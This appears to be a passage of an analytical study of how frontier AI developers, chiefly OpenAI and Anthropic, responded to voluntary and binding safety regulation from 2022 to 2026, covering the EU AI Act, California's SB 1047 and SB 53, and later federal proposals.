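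Later research by Andrew King, who led the first Responsible Care study, supported the same conclusion. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective programmes discipline their members through the threat of government regulation or the power of campaigning organisations. They also need clear and impartial assessment, often by third parties. Responsible Care added outside certification in 2002.

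If voluntary rules work best when companies fear a law, a minister who promises not to legislate weakens them, even if the reason is the usual one, that voluntary rules should have a chance to work first. The British government's position of February 2024 was slightly better than such a promise, since it kept the threat of legislation in case companies failed to do what they had agreed to. A regulator with legal powers would have been a much more convincing threat, because it could act at once.

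### Few companies and fast-changing risks

Very few companies were developing frontier AI, which suited a voluntary scheme. A chemical company could go unnoticed among the roughly 180 members of its trade association, and people outside its neighbourhood rarely distinguished it from the rest of the industry. If Meta or Google refused to sign a safety commitment, journalists would notice the same day. A small group of companies can more easily hold one another to their commitments, but they can also more easily work together to prevent a law. If legislators are impressed by a promise mainly because every company has signed it, the last company to sign has a great deal of influence over whether it works.

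Anthropic, the first developer to publish a scaling policy, was also unlike the typical member of Responsible Care. It later scored highest in the Leverhulme assessment, whereas Responsible Care attracted the dirtier chemical companies. Its policy had features that Responsible Care lacked, such as a stated threshold for autonomy and a promise to stop if a model reached it. These differences are reasons to expect better results from Anthropic's rules than from the chemical industry's codes, but they are weaker reasons to expect much from a company that signs later because staying out would look bad.

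Sanctions were as weak for the AI companies of 2023 as for the chemical companies, and arguably weaker. Expulsion from a trade association is a mild penalty, but a developer that broke its own scaling policy did not face even that. Neither Britain nor the United States had an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for frontier models.

A larger difference is that outsiders could measure how chemical plants performed. A law required thousands of plants to report their releases every year, which made the chemical studies possible, and King and Lenox thought that such an investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries. Outsiders had no such record of AI models' dangerous abilities, and the developers ran most of the tests. Waiting for accidents would not help much either. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure of performance because they are so rare that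 they reveal little about how well a company is run. The same is true of the catastrophes that Anthropic's policy is meant to prevent, and even one would be an unacceptable way to learn that the policy had failed.

A legal duty to report test results would be useful even to people who prefer voluntary rules, because without it nobody outside the companies can tell whether the rules are working. Biden's order went some way towards this, but it required companies to report the results to the government, not to the public.

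The best argument for Christiano's side is that developers can change voluntary rules faster than governments can pass laws. A developer can rewrite its tests within weeks of discovering a new danger, whereas Donelan thought a British law would take about a year. Early laws would probably have contained bad tests, and the policies gave developers a chance to find the flaws before the tests became compulsory. But a developer can weaken its rules as quickly as it can improve them. A law could keep much of this flexibility by requiring each developer to follow its published policy and get a regulator's approval for any changes.

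## What developers did when binding rules were drafted

A developer commits itself to very little by telling a Senate committee that it supports regulation. From 2022 onwards, legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington drafted rules that would have bound the leading AI companies, and the companies had to decide which clauses to support, oppose or try to change. Most of these measures would have required audits or published safety plans, and few would have required permission in advance, so a company could oppose licensing and still support much of what was proposed.

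### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

OpenAI lobbied on a binding law a year before Altman asked Congress for a licensing regime. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described European Commission records that Time magazine had obtained. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent European officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. The draft reserved its strictest duties, such as traceability and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. OpenAI did not want GPT-3 or its image generator, DALL-E 2, classed as high-risk merely because someone could use them for a high-risk purpose.

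One proposed amendment to the EU AI Act would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI recommended dropping the amendment and relying on the Act's labelling rules. It also wanted developers to be able to make urgent safety updates without waiting for a long official assessment. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and gave developers of foundation models a fairly short list of duties.

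The paper also described OpenAI's own safeguards at length, and Perrigo thought the company was suggesting that these should be enough to keep its models out of the high-risk class. If so, this is the closest any developer came to offering voluntary measures in place of a legal duty. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the campaign group Access Now, complained that companies boast about their safety work but object when someone proposes making it the legal minimum. The evidence about OpenAI is not conclusive, because a Commission source said that its staff had not explicitly argued at the June meeting that the company should face lighter rules because of its efforts.

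The lobbying mostly predates ChatGPT, so it can't show that OpenAI was insincere in 2023. But in both the lobbying and Altman's licensing proposal, OpenAI sought rules that would spare the products it was already selling. The high-risk class would have covered those products, whereas the proposed licence would have applied only to more capable models. In the same month as his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the warning.

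### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed the first American bill to put much of a scaling policy into law. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would have to set up a governance programme before training a model. After training, it would have to assess the model's risks, subject to a third-party audit, before using or releasing it. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have to identify their customers and be able to shut down a training run.

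A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee SB 1047's requirements. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that an earlier version of the bill would have had the division review developers' annual certification reports. SB 1047 was not a licensing bill, since reviewing reports is different from approving models. It relied on enforcement through the courts, where the state could sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan even if nobody had been harmed. Companies that sincerely asked for licensing in 2023 had already accepted stricter regulation in principle.

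### What Anthropic asked California to remove

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised its support if the legislature made all of its proposed changes, and no promise if it made only some. The company wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core":

1. Any company training a model that costs more than $100 million must publish a safety and security plan, but the state does not decide what goes in it.
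2. Before any harm occurs, the state mainly enforces honesty. It can act if a company fails to publish or follow a plan, lies about it, or creates an imminent risk of catastrophe.
3. If a catastrophe happens and a poor plan contributed to it, the developer shares the liability, even if somebody else misused the model.

Anthropic wanted to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division and give its remaining power, adjusting the threshold for covered models, to an existing agency that could only raise the threshold. The company also wanted 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours. It asked the legislature to remove the courts' power to order the deletion of a model's weights, and would have allowed a few heavily protected copies to survive. Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's own policy, senior staff were to consider deletion themselves if a model had already passed into the next safety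 level.

Anthropic's stated reason for opposing early enforcement was inexperience. Its leaders had spent months on its scaling policy, yet the first product launch under the policy still revealed many ambiguities. It argued that state officials who had never built a frontier model would probably do worse, and that companies might then waste effort on useless requirements. This is a good argument against detailed rules in 2024, but it is harder to reconcile with Amodei's July 2023 testimony, when he wanted the law to make developers meet a standard before deployment.

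Liability after the event also has a weakness that Anthropic did not address in the letter. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is

$500 billion ÷ 1,000 = $500 million.

A company worth $20 billion can't pay more than that in damages, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe gives it an expected liability of at most $20 million. If money were its only motive, it would spend no more than that to prevent an expected loss of $500 million. Liability therefore deters ordinary accidents much better than catastrophes, which were the subject of the bill. An official who can act beforehand isn't limited by what the company could pay afterward.

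### Two letters of 21 August

The legislature accepted many of Anthropic's amendments. It dropped the planned division and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, but kept compulsory audits. In a letter on 21 August, Amodei told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this.

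Anthropic valued the duty to publish a safety plan because some developers still had none and nothing stopped the others from making misleading statements about theirs. But it disliked that, even after the amendments, a state agency could issue binding requirements for the auditors and the attorney general could seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop something) before any harm had happened.

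Amodei also wrote in the letter that rules prescribing particular safeguards could make more sense once the industry had settled on good practices, perhaps in as little as two to three years. That would be between August 2026 and August 2027.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. It mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China. It also said that California would be competing with Washington for the few people who understood the subject, and that developers might leave the state. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to state officials enforcing safety plans, though it did not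 argue that the plans themselves were unreasonable.

A preference for federal rules is consistent with OpenAI's June 2023 request, which it made to a federal agency, so the test is which federal bills it supported. OpenAI named three in the letter. One would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would fund AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would impose a duty on developers, let alone require a licence. OpenAI also praised Biden's executive order for its "voluntary commitments" without mentioning that the order's reporting duty was compulsory.

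OpenAI had asked for licensing when no bill existed. Fourteen months later, when a legislature was close to passing a weaker bill, OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the wrong government was acting. It may have held both views sincerely, but despite its support for licensing, it had not yet supported any measure that would bind it.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His main objection was that the bill covered only the most expensive models. He wrote that a small specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

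Newsom's reasoning for the veto is closer to IBM's "precision regulation" than to either developer's letter. He rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not cite the companies' scaling policies or their White House promises as a reason to do without a law. If voluntary rules displaced SB 1047, they must have influenced him in ways he did not mention. If the veto needs an explanation beyond his stated reasons, lobbying by companies and members of Congress is a simpler one.

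### The case for targeted regulation

A month after the veto, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. It repeated Amodei's line from Bletchley that scaling policies were a prototype for regulation and not a substitute, and this time it described the regulation. Developers would have to publish a scaling policy and the results of their risk evaluations, and someone would verify both.

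Anthropic accepted that publishing a policy was not enough, since a company could publish a very weak one. It suggested that regulators might name the dangers a policy must cover, or set standards it must meet. Setting standards is closer to licensing than the July letter was, because officials would judge the policy's content. But Anthropic did not commit to any one mechanism, and it did not propose that anyone approve models before release.

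It also answered Newsom's point about regulating uses, much as Senator Hirono had answered IBM in 2023, and added that the underlying model is the easiest thing to track because making one takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

### Altman and prior approval

On 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate, which Republicans now controlled. Asked how a system of prior government approval for AI models would affect America's position in the race with China, he said it would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Tech Policy Press, which published a transcript, instead described the proposal as requiring developers to vet their own systems before release. Rejecting compulsory self-testing would be a much more extreme position than rejecting a licence. In either case, Altman had turned against something he requested in 2023,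 when he wanted both a licence and tests that a model must pass.

Altman supported some regulation. He told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, Tech Brew reported, and he agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. But he was the least enthusiastic of the four witnesses about one of the mildest measures discussed, having the federal standards agency, NIST, set standards for AI. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether this was needed, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses, including Microsoft's Brad Smith, said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

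That September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the successor to their one-page framework of 2023, which had lacked a penalty. The act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. A developer that refused to take part could not lawfully deploy an advanced model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. However, deployment depends on taking part in the programme, so a developer whose model produced an alarming result could apparently still release it.

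### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a bill much closer to what the developers were already doing. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It is a disclosure law, with no licence and no state agency to approve the frameworks. The state senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

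Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September. It preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them, and it praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* pointed out that many developers already followed the practices the bill required. Anthropic also wanted parts of the bill strengthened, calling for more detailed testing requirements and pointing to gaps in the compute thresholds.

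Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while two trade groups, CTA and Chamber of Progress, were lobbying against it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. OpenAI had taken a middle course in August, when it wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they joined the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

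SB 53 is a nearly ideal test of a company that has published its own rules, because it makes the company's promise legally binding and applies the same duty to competitors. Anthropic passed, though this required little of it because the law let the company decide what its framework would contain. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on 19 December that Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply, less than two weeks before the law took effect.

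Anthropic endorsed SB 53, although the bill fell short of what the company had called for in its own letters. In July 2024 Anthropic had wanted liability to back up the published plans, and that August it had warned that disclosure alone would leave only the "very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 contains no such liability. Anthropic had opposed an earlier bill that went further than its proposal until the legislature cut that bill back.

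### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 did. It dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the old commitments, the policy relied on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

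A company that stops while its rivals continue gives up its competitive position, and the dangerous model may be built anyway. In 2023, ARC Evals had allowed for this only as a last resort, but Version 3.0 made competitors' behaviour an ordinary part of the decision.

Amodei later described a second difficulty with fixed commitments. In Anthropic's experience with its own policy, he said, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest dangers never appear on the list. That explains why a company would rewrite its tests, but not why it would give up the promise to stop, which is useful whatever the tests are.

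SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, but lets the developer decide whether that framework includes a promise to pause. Anthropic could therefore remove its promise without permission, which it would have needed if the promise had been a licence condition.

### "Policy on the AI Exponential"

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked for the power that his company had opposed in California. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that governments should regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would undergo compulsory third-party tests for four dangers:

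- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of an AI system
- automated AI research that could make the other three arrive sooner.

If testing showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. A government agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private bodies to do it. Developers would also have to protect their weights and report incidents promptly.

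This comes close to licensing. The state could block a model because it was dangerous, which the Blumenthal–Hawley framework never clearly allowed. But Amodei did not say whether a company could deploy a model if officials did nothing. An aircraft cannot enter service until the regulator certifies its design. In American merger control, companies notify the government, wait, and go ahead unless it objects. His comparison suggests the first system, but a power "to block or deter deployment" would also fit the second. The proposal covers release but not training, so a company could already have a dangerous model, protected by the security rules, before anyone had the power to object.

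Amodei attributed the change to better evidence about the risks. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, and a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. Anthropic therefore began by supporting disclosure measures, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also provides for audits. He wrote that such measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that a frontier model could pose a real threat to computer security.

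The account simplifies the record. In July 2023, when the evidence was weakest, Amodei had already asked the Senate for tests that a model must pass, so his position moved from compulsory tests to disclosure and back. He also wrote in 2026 that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, although in October 2024 Anthropic had called itself positive about the bill overall. But his August 2024 letter to Newsom supports his account. He wrote in it that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years, and he asked for them 22 months later.

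Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), within days of the essay the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. If that account is right, the government could already restrict a model without the independent tests he wanted done first.

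### Voluntary review and mandatory rules

The Trump administration's executive order of June 2026 created a much weaker, voluntary arrangement, which Amodei welcomed as an incremental step. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to some advanced models for review before release. OpenAI took part with its Astra model, the first it rated "critical" for cyber capability, and Altman called the review a "productive process" on 2 September.

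A week later OpenAI went further and sought compulsory national regulation, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Sixteen months earlier, Altman had doubted that the country needed NIST to write standards. The new position is consistent with OpenAI's argument against SB 1047, which was always that the federal government should make the rules. But rules can be mandatory without requiring developers to get permission to release a model. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, with its published frameworks and paid audits, would satisfy a request for national rules without giving an official the power to refuse a release.

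On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development, and no court can enforce it. The signatures are weak evidence of whether the companies want a law, since a developer would have reason to sign whether it hoped for a statute or hoped to avoid one.

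### The record

| Date | Measure | Type | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Draft EU AI Act | Safety duties for high-risk systems | OpenAI: keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk class |
| July 2024 | SB 1047 before amendment | Audit, with lawsuits before harm | Anthropic: support only if amended |
| August 2024 | SB 1047 as amended | Audit, with narrower powers before harm | Anthropic: benefits probably exceed costs. OpenAI: opposed |
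| May 2025 | Government approval of models, as a general idea | Prior permission | OpenAI: "disastrous" |
| 2025 | SB 53 | Disclosure | Anthropic: endorsed. OpenAI: let federal or European arrangements count |
| 2025–2026 | RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure, with audits in Illinois | Anthropic: supported both |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's own proposal | Compulsory testing, with state power to block release | Anthropic: proposed it |
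| September 2026 | National rules | Mandatory, but not necessarily prior permission | OpenAI: asked for them |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits | Both signed |

Anthropic's conduct up to 2025 fits the prediction that a developer will back a law built on its own framework more readily than one that lets officials overrule that framework. Its support for SB 1047 rose as the legislature cut back the state's powers under the bill to act before harm occurred. It supported SB 53 most strongly. That law lets the state seek fines from a developer that does not publish its framework, makes false statements or fails to follow the framework, but does not let the state dictate what the framework contains. This is close to the early enforcement Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. Anthropic also asked for more testing in SB 53 and supported the other state laws, so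 it did not simply want the weakest law available.

OpenAI fits the prediction less well, because it did not readily back either kind. It opposed SB 1047, even though the bill would have required a safety plan similar to the company's own Preparedness Framework. On SB 53, it asked for companies to be allowed to meet the state's requirements by other means. Until September 2026, the strongest binding measure it had asked for was the licence of 2023, which Altman had since disowned.

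In 2026 both companies moved towards supporting stricter law, and Anthropic went much further and gave more detail. Neither shift has been seriously tested yet. Anthropic wrote its own proposal, so it could leave out whatever it disliked. The senators' Risk Evaluation Act, by contrast, was already before Congress, but Amodei did not mention it in his essay, though he named two export-control bills.

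### Other reasons to oppose a bill

A company can oppose a bad bill without opposing regulation, and some critics of SB 1047 did not sell AI models. In a letter to the speaker of the state assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Some of Anthropic's requests would have fixed defects in the bill, such as wording that might have prevented outsiders from testing a model until somebody had already tested it. But such defects don't explain the request to abolish the oversight body, and they hardly explain OpenAI's letter, whose argument would have applied even to a perfectly drafted state law.

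Competition explains more of OpenAI's record. The company cited China in 2024, and Altman rejected prior approval in 2025 while answering a question about the race with China. Competition is also relevant to Anthropic's record. SB 53 placed little burden on the company and obliged slower rivals to catch up. A state power to block releases would make all developers stop together, which would solve the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Such a law would serve both Anthropic's self-interest and safety, so the company's support for it can't show which mattered more.

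The political climate is a simpler explanation for Altman's change of tone, since each time OpenAI's position was close to what the people in power wanted to hear. In 2023 he faced senators who wanted to regulate. In 2025 he faced a committee chairman, Ted Cruz, who compared even government guidance on best practices to Orwell. By September 2026 the administration itself was reviewing models.

Both companies would prefer to say that new evidence of danger changed their positions, and for Anthropic this explanation has real support. Anthropic had predicted roughly when it would favour stricter rules, and it did so at about that time, although it had become a far larger business with more to lose from a blocked release. OpenAI made no comparable forecast. It did call for mandatory rules in the same month it released its first model with a critical cyber rating, but a company about to release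 such a model also has reason to want the government to share the responsibility.
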